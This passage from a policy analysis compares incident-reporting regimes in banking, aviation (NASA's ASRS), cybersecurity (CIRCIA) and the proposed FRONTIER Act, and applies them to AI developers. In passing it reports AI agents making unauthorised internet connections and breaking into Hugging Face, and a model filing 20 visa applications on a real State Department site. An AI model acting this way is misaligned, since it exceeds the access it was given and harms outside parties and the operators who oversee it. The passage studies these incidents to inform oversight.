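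Random selection is a pessimistic assumption, because officials could first sort the reports using software or a ranking supplied by the developer. The table shows what happens if sorting leaves fewer reports to choose from without removing any of the important ones.

| How the agency chooses | Reports in the pile | Important ones in the pile | Average found by investigating 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
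| The developer has already used its judgment | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| At random | 100 | 4 | 0.4 |
| At random after sorting to 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| After sorting to 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

If the agency can sort reports well enough, it does better under heavy penalties, because the developer's own judgment missed one danger. The larger file also helps investigators after something goes wrong. A report on the unauthorised internet use that an OpenAI team saw in late May 2026 would probably have looked minor in June, but an investigator searching the file after the Hugging Face break-in would have known at once that the trouble had started earlier.

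A developer's ranking is reliable only if the developer has reason to rank honestly. If officials can use a high ranking as proof that the company knew about a danger, its lawyers will prefer to rank everything the same.

### Run sizes and risk assessments

Compulsion should work well for the size and dates of a training run if the law defines them. An inspector can check, for example, whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations. A nervous developer might also report a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, but officials could quickly set that report aside because it would show that the run was below the threshold.

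Legislators can also control the volume of factual reports by changing the threshold that triggers them. GAO reported FinCEN's estimate that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Moving a compute threshold should have a similarly direct effect on notices of training runs. But people can avoid a clear threshold by staying under it, as criminals do when they split deposits. A developer could do the same by dividing training into stages, unless the law counts the stages together.

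Risk assessments are more like suspicious activity reports. A developer doesn't know for certain whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and an inspector can't look up the right answer. If the law punishes a developer only for dangers it failed to mention, it is safest for the developer to mention every danger. This would probably lead to longer reports rather than more of them. Takáts suggests that the growing length of audit reports may be a sign of the same problem, and compares them to product warnings that customers no longer read. A 300-page risk report that lists every danger as possible gives officials little help in choosing what to investigate.

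In test results, the scores and the testers' methods are facts, but whether the testers tried hard enough is a judgment. A legislature could therefore require the facts and the records behind an assessment, penalize omissions and falsification, and be more lenient about the conclusion. Similarly, Takáts proposes exempting banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period.

Takáts's other remedy, a fee for each report, suits AI less well. A fee makes a bank consider whether a report is worth filing. But a bank reports on its customers, while an AI developer reports on itself, and each report already requires legal work and may hurt the developer's reputation. In the disclosure-cost model discussed earlier, raising the cost of reporting leads more developers with bad news to stay silent.

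The main reason for caution in applying the lessons of banking to AI is that a bank loses little by reporting an innocent customer, whereas a developer that files 100 alarming reports about its own model may frighten buyers and regulators. So far the problem in AI seems to be too few reports, as with the RubyGems incident. For now, heavier penalties might well produce more useful reports, as inspections did in Italy, though nobody knows how large a penalty would be too large.

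A handful of developers are also unlikely to overwhelm an agency the way about 335,000 registered financial institutions and other filers can. If 15 developers each sent 100 reports a month, they would send 18,000 a year, less than half a percent of the suspicious activity reports that FinCEN receives. Ten officials could read them all at about seven each per working day, although investigating them would take far longer. The total would rise if developers connected their monitoring tools directly to the agency. A company running millions of AI agents could generate more alerts in a day than its staff could read in a year, and a law that punished it for leaving any out would give it a good reason to send them all.

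## Protected voluntary reports in aviation and among AI companies

Governments can also encourage reporting by promising not to punish the people who report. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and other aviation workers in the United States voluntarily report mistakes and hazards. Under a voluntary agreement in place since March 2025, six leading AI companies share information with each other but not with the government.

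### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

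The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to someone else, so it pays NASA, which does not regulate pilots or airlines, to run the system. NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from also working for the FAA or an airline.

Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next:

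1. The reporter describes the event on a form, which has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days.
3. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and the FAA. These reports keep their names.
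4. For any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report.
6. They enter the most useful reports in a public database, merging those about the same event, and destroy the originals.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever is able to fix it.

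Most aviation reports now reach NASA through airlines. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the paperwork burden, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 85% of them forwarded from airlines' own reporting systems. The worker fills in one form, which takes about 30 minutes, and the airline passes selected parts to NASA. Workers therefore have to report only once, but the employer sees the report first, so NASA cannot hide the reporter's identity from the employer.

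### What immunity covers

A reporter gets two protections. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids it to use them for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller. It may then record a finding against the reporter, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

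- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

Because NASA returns the strip, it keeps nothing that could expose the reporter, and the reporter has the proof needed to claim the waiver.

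ASRS supplements compulsory reporting. The FAA says people must still file any other reports that existing rules require, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. NASA (2021) describes ASRS as complementary to these compulsory systems because it focuses on the precursors of severe events. Aviation is therefore evidence for combining compulsory accident reports with protected reports of near misses, but not for relying on voluntary reports alone.

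### What the reports achieve

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million since 1976 and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

Many of the fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct a discrepancy between two navigation charts. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight. NASA cannot order any of these changes. It also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents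 the system has prevented.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report. NASA would receive 100 reports if crews reported 10% of 1,000 near misses or 20% of 500. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* relays NASA's view that a surge in 2023 was a good sign. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a group that runs a related programme, suggested that better safety might explain a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June, but acknowledged that people might just have been reporting less.

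The waiver probably also skews the reports toward rule violations, because it gives pilots who have broken a rule and fear discovery a strong reason to file within 10 days, while those who merely noticed a hazard would file only out of goodwill.

NASA asserts that removing the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data, but nobody appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from air traffic controllers, who filed far more reports after they got a separate voluntary programme, the Flight Safety Foundation found. ASRS officials judged those reports more candid and detailed. But controllers could already report to ASRS, which was also protected, so the comparison does not show what happens without protection.

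### Nine industries compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table gives the general tendencies it found.

| | Mandatory systems | Voluntary systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reporter | Companies and other organisations | Employees, users, the public and companies |
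| Usual event | Severe harm, such as a death | Near misses and hazards as well as harm |
| Usual recipient | A regulator | Often an agency that cannot punish |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the recipient, sometimes confidential | Often hidden if reporters fear retaliation |
| Main purpose | Holding someone responsible | Learning from mistakes |

Systems that pursue both purposes are rare because the prospect of a fine discourages people from explaining what they did wrong. Wei and Heim suggest that a government pursuing both may need separate systems.

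Mandatory reporting has had measurable benefits. A 2023 study by Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The study measured harm to consumers, not the quality of the reports, but it suggests that a duty to report can make companies more careful.

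NASA's involvement does not guarantee that a reporting system will succeed. NASA also runs a confidential system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. In 2025 NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year. A railway worker's protection depends on an agreement between the employer and the rail regulator, so a company can keep its staff out of the system by not signing.

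Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and AI can cause harm in many industries at once. Unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA's close relations with airlines could also be a poor example for a regulator that has to stay independent of a few powerful companies.

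### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The AI industry's nearest equivalent does not hide who is reporting. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, agreed to share safety information with one another. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

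- vulnerabilities and flaws, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or tamper with models;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to test models, improve safeguards or look for the same flaw in their own systems. The Forum also set up legal protections for intellectual property and for compliance with competition law. A company can therefore warn its rivals about a dangerous capability with less fear that they will use the details to build a better product.

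After about a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It later said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but did not say how many items members had shared or describe a flaw a member had fixed. The claim is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, but outsiders cannot check it.

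The agreement does not cover the dates or sizes of training runs. It also leaves out developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other companies.

### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns governments that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting requirements. The Forum gave no data or example to support this claim, which also suits its members. In June, the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that he wanted more information sharing between companies and government instead of new mandates, according to Legis1. The Forum does accept compulsory incident reports, provided the law defines them precisely and leaves near misses to voluntary channels.

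Evidence from other fields gives the claim some support. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey covers only what individuals say they would do, so it does not show how much a company with a legal department would withhold.

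The claim also concerns only duties that sharing itself triggers. Under the state AI laws, a company must report a critical safety incident whether or not it tells the Forum. Sharing could still increase its legal risk, since a message to five rivals would help prove when the company knew about the incident. Lawmakers could borrow the FAA's solution and forbid officials to use the message as evidence, while still requiring the company to report the incident. That would address most of the Forum's concern.

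The break-ins of summer 2026 show the limits of relying on voluntary sharing. The agreement was sixteen months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents that they had not discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic, Meta and Google, which later disclosed break-ins, all belong to the Forum. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had told them about its warning signs in May and June, which would have allowed them to search their records earlier.

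Unlike the Forum, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends requiring companies to report near misses. It would also test a safe harbour for those that report early and candidly. A law that covers only serious harm would miss most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. But a law that covers every near miss could lead to defensive reporting.

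In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices cover significant actions that an AI agent takes without being told to and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. This is much broader than the definition in the state laws. Hoefer thinks it fits an incident that Anthropic had disclosed that month, in which a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load.

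Companies may hesitate to use these channels because a candid report carries legal risk and because the NSA, which helps decide which models the government will review, is less detached than NASA is in aviation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan an industry body that would set standards for incident reports (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body would be further from government and closer to the companies, so it might win their trust more easily than a regulator would, but the public would have less reason to trust it.

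AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot, modelled on aviation, for sharing lessons between countries. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to exchange. Wong pointed out that businesses and governments using AI also see near misses, which may not trigger any existing duty to report.

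### What carries over to training runs

Anonymity is the hardest part of the aviation system to copy. NASA estimated from 2008 data that American aviation had about 850,000 potential reporters, so a report without a name or an airline could come from any of thousands of people. If only five companies train frontier models, a random guess at the source has a one in five chance of being right. If the report mentions a run above 10^26 operations in July and only two of the five had one, the chance rises to one in two. The type of chip might then identify the company. Analysts could delete the size, date and hardware, but other developers may need those facts to tell whether they have the same problem.

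An anonymous notice of a planned training run would defeat its purpose, because officials need to know who is responsible. Immunity would give companies no reason to send a notice, because planning a run is not a mistake that needs forgiving. Officials also cannot infer from voluntary reports how many runs have taken place, so these notices belong with aviation's compulsory reports. Confidentiality would still help, since the Forum's agreement shows that even rivals will exchange some sensitive information if they can limit who sees it and how it is used.

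Protected reports would be more useful for surprises during training, such as a model trying to leave its test environment. But the FAA's waiver would need changes before it could apply to a company. A pilot can go a whole career without a violation, but a developer may run thousands of tests a year. If a regulator had a 20% chance of finding a violation each year, it would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one within five years. At that rate, most companies would soon lose their eligibility under the five-year condition. A regulator could instead withhold the waiver only from companies that repeat the same failure.

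Aviation treats companies differently from individuals. Manufacturers that find they have broken a rule can report it through a separate programme, described in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). Under another FAA self-disclosure policy, the agency can refuse leniency if it doubts whether the company is qualified to operate, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*.

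Employees of AI companies are a closer match for pilots. A large developer has many engineers, so an independent recipient could hide who wrote a report even if the company was obvious. But engineers have no government licence to lose, so a waiver like the FAA's would help them little. Protection from dismissal and lawsuits would matter more, and the experience of the railways suggests that it should not depend on the employer's consent. If only six people worked on a test, the employer might still guess who had reported it once officials asked about it. Officials could make this harder by sending the same questions to every developer.

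## Duplicate requests in cybersecurity reporting

A company that suffers a cyberattack in the United States may have to report it to several federal agencies, each with its own form and deadline. Officials have studied this overlap for years, and in 2022 Congress passed a law to reduce it, but the rule needed to carry out the law was still awaiting approval in late 2026. Nobody appears to have counted duplicate requests to AI developers.

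### How many agencies ask

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) created a council of agencies to make incident reporting more consistent. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew on the council's work for a September 2023 report to Congress. The leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed, according to *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023). *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (IT Brew, 2023) reports that 22 agencies had 45 reporting requirements in force and that DHS expected 7 more.

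HealthITSecurity explains that the requirements differed in what counted as an incident, how soon a company had to report it, what the report had to contain and how to submit it. A table of federal rules from the R Street Institute (2022) shows large differences. Chemical plants reported "significant" incidents, but each plant defined the word in its own security programme, and the deadline was unclear. Federal agencies had to report most of their own incidents within an hour of identifying them.

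In July 2026, financial companies described to GAO a typical case in which one incident had three reporting deadlines, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The table adds what starts the clock for each deadline.

| Recipient | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| National Credit Union Administration | 72 hours | A reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred |
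| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, under CIRCIA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, or the ransom payment |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days | The company's decision that the incident matters to investors |

If a company recognises an attack at 9 a.m. on a Friday and decides at once that it matters to investors, the 72-hour reports are due on Monday morning and the investor disclosure on Thursday. Keeping track of these dates is easier than deciding whether the event meets each definition while staff are still finding out what happened.

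GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 required companies to report incidents, to a total of 27 agencies. The increase from the earlier count of 45 is not a reliable measure of growth, because GAO used its own method. It searched the federal regulations for keywords, usually counted each part of the code separately, and warned that others might not get exactly the same results.

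No company faces all 48 rules. Fifteen apply to financial services, 11 to transport, 7 to information technology and 2 to energy. GAO called the rules "potentially" duplicative because they required the same type of report. It did not compare the forms to find out how many required the same facts, so the number of true duplicates is unknown.

AI developers that sell to the government could face similar overlaps. In GAO's information technology examples, federal contractors may have to send similar security plans and audits to every agency they work for. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reports that another set of rules will soon require contractors to report breaches of sensitive data within 72 hours.

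### What the overlap costs

Nobody appears to have measured how many staff hours duplicate reports take or how much they delay the response to an attack. The best available evidence is testimony from representatives of seven industries, whom GAO questioned for another 2026 report, also titled *Cybersecurity Regulations*. Several said that reporting to multiple agencies left less time to deal with incidents. One said, "We want to spend time responding to an incident instead of checking boxes". Another already had to report incidents to a regulator within an hour, and expected CIRCIA to add a second report within 72 hours.

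These people have direct experience, but they also want lighter regulation, and "several" meant three or four of them. They found the overall effect hard to estimate because industries differ so much. Their account of the timing is still convincing, because reports are due in the first hours and days, when the people who understand the attack are also trying to stop it. A large AI developer can hire more lawyers, but it may have only a few engineers who know what a particular model did.

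Ampyx Cyber suggests that the effect extends to what reports contain. It thinks some electricity companies disclose only what the rules require, partly because they worry about where sensitive details will end up. This is one consultancy's impression, and it concerns trust in the recipients more than the number of forms, but each additional recipient does put those details in one more place.

### What the 2022 Act changes

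Before CIRCIA, the government relied mostly on companies' voluntary reports of attacks. Congress moved to a mandatory system after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Once the rule takes effect, companies in critical industries must report serious incidents and ransom payments to CISA. Under the U.S. Code, a company that pays a ransom before the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident can report both the incident and the payment in a single report.

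The Act also requires a federal agency that receives an incident report from a company to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA has the same time to make the reports it receives available to other appropriate agencies. Agencies must set out these arrangements in written agreements, which they should publish as far as practicable. Under the U.S. Code, the agreements must ensure that CISA receives a report by the company's own deadline. If a bank tells its regulator about an attack 60 hours after recognising it, the regulator therefore has 12 hours, instead of 24, to forward the report before the bank's 72-hour deadline.

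A company does not have to report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency "substantially similar information" within a similar time. This exception, also in the U.S. Code, applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement. Otherwise, the company must file both reports.

The exception removes the report to CISA but doesn't oblige any other agency to give up its own. If a company already reports the same incident to three regulators, CIRCIA adds a fourth report, and the exception can at most bring the total back to three. Reducing it to one would require all three regulators to accept the report to CISA in place of their own.

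The Act gives regulators a reason to accept reports made through CISA. Governments generally may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate or punish that company, but this restriction does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty through CISA. The exception makes the single report more useful to regulators but candour riskier for the company. In aviation, pilots can speak freely to NASA because the regulator does not use their reports as evidence. A report-once rule that merges a protected report with a regulatory one may save time but lead to less detailed reports.

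If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for the information directly, and can issue a subpoena if that doesn't work.

### Four years without a rule

CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. It missed that deadline and aimed for May 2026. In March it cancelled public meetings with industry because its funding had lapsed, and it held them in June instead. By July it had moved its target to September.

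Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. Outsiders cannot check this yet, because the rule's text has not been released. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October, and the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text was not public. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November, and no final rule appears to have come out by early December.

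Other efforts have stalled. The 2023 DHS report made eight recommendations, including a model definition of a reportable incident, but DHS had not reported any progress on them by May 2026, according to GAO. A forum for regulators to discuss consistency had been inactive since late 2024. An agency can add a reporting requirement on its own, but every agency involved, and sometimes Congress, must agree to remove an overlap.

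In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) sees CIRCIA as a warning for AI laws that refer to a "critical safety incident". Four years after CIRCIA passed, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents it covers. Few agencies have yet built their own forms and definitions around AI incidents, so agreeing on shared ones now would be easier than reconciling dozens later.

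### What a report-once system needs

To share a single report, agencies must first agree on a common definition of the events that require it. For training runs, the definition would have to settle the questions about training stages and number formats that BIS left open. Someone must also have the authority to interpret the definition, because different agencies can apply the same words differently.

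The common form can have a core set of questions that every agency uses and short sections for particular agencies. Suppose five agencies each ask 20 questions, 12 of which are the same. Separate forms require 100 answers, while a shared form requires 12 + (5 × 8) = 52. The reduction is smaller if agencies add questions just because the form exists. The electricity industry already has a small example. According to Ampyx Cyber, companies can also use the Department of Energy's incident form to make the report required by the industry's reliability standards.

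Agreements between agencies determine who receives which parts of a report, how quickly, and whether they may pass them on. A central recipient reduces the number of agreements needed. If 27 agencies each made an agreement with every other, they would need 351 (27 × 26 ÷ 2), but if one of them served as the central recipient, they would need only 26. Even then, the agreements would take time to negotiate. Khan argues that government does not yet have usable arrangements for sharing data about frontier AI between its agencies, and that classified information may be harder to pass on than to gather.

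The recipient also needs to store reports securely and protect them from people inside the government as well as hackers. In January 2025 an executive order required agency heads to give staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary cost-cutting body, full access to unclassified records. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance that several agencies had protected their systems and data. An AI developer asked to hand over its training plans would reasonably want a statute to limit access, since a later president could change an agency's policy with one order.

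A record of everyone who opens a report would help investigators trace a leak. It would also show which reports, and which parts of them, officials read. FinCEN has had little such information about reports from banks. With a complete record, a recipient could drop questions whose answers nobody had looked at for two years.

Finally, the system needs a rule about follow-up questions. Without one, a company could file a single form and then receive duplicate requests by telephone. Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, CIRCIA's exception for similar reports does not stop CISA from contacting a company that has reported to another agency. That is sensible in an emergency, but for less urgent questions, an agency could be required to check the stored report first and send only unanswered questions through the single recipient. Agencies should still be free to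 ask different questions, such as whether a stolen model could help design a pathogen.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The United States has a general law to limit needless federal requests for information. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress rewrote in 1995, requires most federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before putting the same questions to ten or more people or organisations within a year. The agency must estimate the burden and invite public comment for 60 days. It then sends its request to the office, and the public has another 30 days to comment. BIS produced its disputed estimate of the burden on AI developers as part of this process.

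The agency must also certify that the request does not unnecessarily duplicate information it could reasonably get elsewhere. This is weaker than a report-once rule, because an agency can argue that it has no reasonable access to answers another agency holds in confidence. Approval still matters to companies, because an agency can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request that lacks the required approval.

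The Act covers voluntary requests as well as compulsory ones, because both take time to answer. NASA, for instance, has to justify the paperwork for its voluntary aviation reporting system. A standard questionnaire inviting AI developers to describe their training runs could need approval for the same reason.

The regulations under the Act make the ten-person threshold harder for an agency to avoid than the number of leading developers, about five, would suggest. They treat any reporting requirement in a rule of general application as reaching ten or more people, and they presume the same of questions addressed to all or most of an industry. An agency could try to rebut that presumption by showing that the industry has fewer than ten members. Individual negotiations with one or two companies, like those over AI releases in summer 2026, probably fall outside the Act.

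Other exemptions matter for AI. The Act does not apply to investigations of particular companies, non-standard follow-up questions that clarify an approved form, or intelligence activities, which could include some of the NSA's work. Congress also exempted CIRCIA reports from the approval process, so the country's largest new incident reporting system will not go through the usual check for duplication.

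A little-noticed section of the Act lets the director of the Office of Management and Budget designate one agency to collect information on behalf of several, if that would meet their needs and other laws allow the sharing. In principle, the director could do this for AI without a new statute. But the designation would not require developers to answer, and it could not override confidentiality laws that forbid an agency from sharing what it collects.

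### Europe's single entry point

The European Commission proposed a different remedy in November 2025, alongside its changes to the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run one website for reporting incidents under several EU laws, including those on data protection, network security and the digital resilience of banks. A company would enter the information once, and the site would send it to the authorities responsible under each law.

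The authorities would keep their own powers, and most of the legal tests for reporting would stay different. The proposal would bring some deadlines closer together. For example, companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data, and would report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. But the main network security law would still require a first warning within 24 hours. A shared website would save companies from entering the same facts repeatedly, but their lawyers would still have to work out which laws apply.

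The website was not yet in use in December 2026. The proposal gives ENISA and the authorities 18 months after the law takes effect before companies have to report through the website, so even if the law had been adopted quickly, this requirement would have started in 2027 at the earliest. The proposed list of laws left out the AI Act, so developers would still report serious incidents to the AI Office separately.

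### One recipient or several

Industry strongly favours a single recipient. Frank Cilluffo, a cybersecurity specialist writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wants companies to "report once and leave it to government agencies to share among themselves", and sees CIRCIA as the place to start. GAO reports that participants in its 2025 panels also suggested giving one body authority over the various cybersecurity regulators. That goes much further than sharing a form, since one body would decide what all the others may ask.

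Agencies have good reasons to ask different questions about one event. If an AI agent breaks into a bank's computer systems, CISA needs technical details to warn other possible victims, the bank's regulator needs to know whether customers can still reach their money, and the Securities and Exchange Commission wants investors to learn of any large loss. A single recipient without these agencies' expertise might leave out the question that matters most to one of them.

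Overlapping reports can also reveal gaps. Ampyx Cyber describes how electricity companies had reported incidents to the Department of Energy that did not reach the body that sets the industry's reliability standards. This discrepancy was part of the evidence behind a federal order to widen the reporting duty. If only one channel had existed, regulators might have taken its low numbers as good news. The two systems exposed the gap because they had different thresholds, so asking the same question twice would not have revealed it. The example supports collecting different kinds of information, which a single recipient could also do.

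The security argument is harder to settle. A single store of developers' training plans, test results and security weaknesses would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Several stores are safer only if each holds something different. Suppose any government store has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and a company sends the same full report to five agencies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. A single store would be the worse choice only if it were nearly five times as likely to be breached as an ordinary one.

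The single recipient loses this advantage if it emails complete copies to the other four agencies. It would do better to let those agencies' staff read the relevant parts on its own system. The most sensitive material, such as instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards, could stay with the specialists who need it, with only a note in the central file that it exists.

A single recipient may also lose staff or funding, or overlook a warning that another agency would have recognised. CISA cancelled meetings in March 2026 because of a lapse in funding, although an agency in that position would presumably keep taking urgent reports. Companies could have a second agency to contact when the usual recipient doesn't respond, and that agency could have 24 hours to forward the report, as federal agencies do now under CIRCIA.

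## Bills and proposals for a single US recipient

Several 2026 proposals would make the Commerce Department the main federal recipient of AI reports. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, is a House bill that would replace most state reporting with reports to one new Commerce official. Based on their published terms, none of them appears to require developers to announce a training run before it starts.

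### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of the tiers below it.

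| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire a yearly auditor and send confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
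| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not have to submit summaries of risk from internal use, even if all its models were internal.

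Developers would submit the summaries every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with the government. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive them, along with incident reports, and would also write the rules and license the outside assessors. The bill does not mention CAISI, although an earlier draft from Rep. Obernolte's office in June, *The Great American AI Act*, had a part about it.

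The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's worry that a developer can comply with state law by promising and assessing little. In the top tier, the outside assessor would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas the yearly auditor would check only whether the company kept its promises.

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill. The bill also defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

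OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition, if the models were above the compute threshold. It might even have had to report in late May, when a team saw agents using the internet without permission. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company's lawyers could argue that a few unauthorised connections fall short of it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

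The bill exempts the outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports or summaries of internal risk. Officials would still have to limit access to those, and the general exemption for trade secrets would probably cover parts of them. The bill does not stop the government from using an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it.

### Registration without notice of a run

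A large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file to develop a frontier model. As in New York and Illinois, the statement would cover the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its training runs. The developer would have to renew it every year and whenever the information changed materially. If Congress added planned training runs to the required contents, the duty to update the statement would require developers to give notice of them.

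The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover strong models trained with less computation, such as most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### What would happen to state laws

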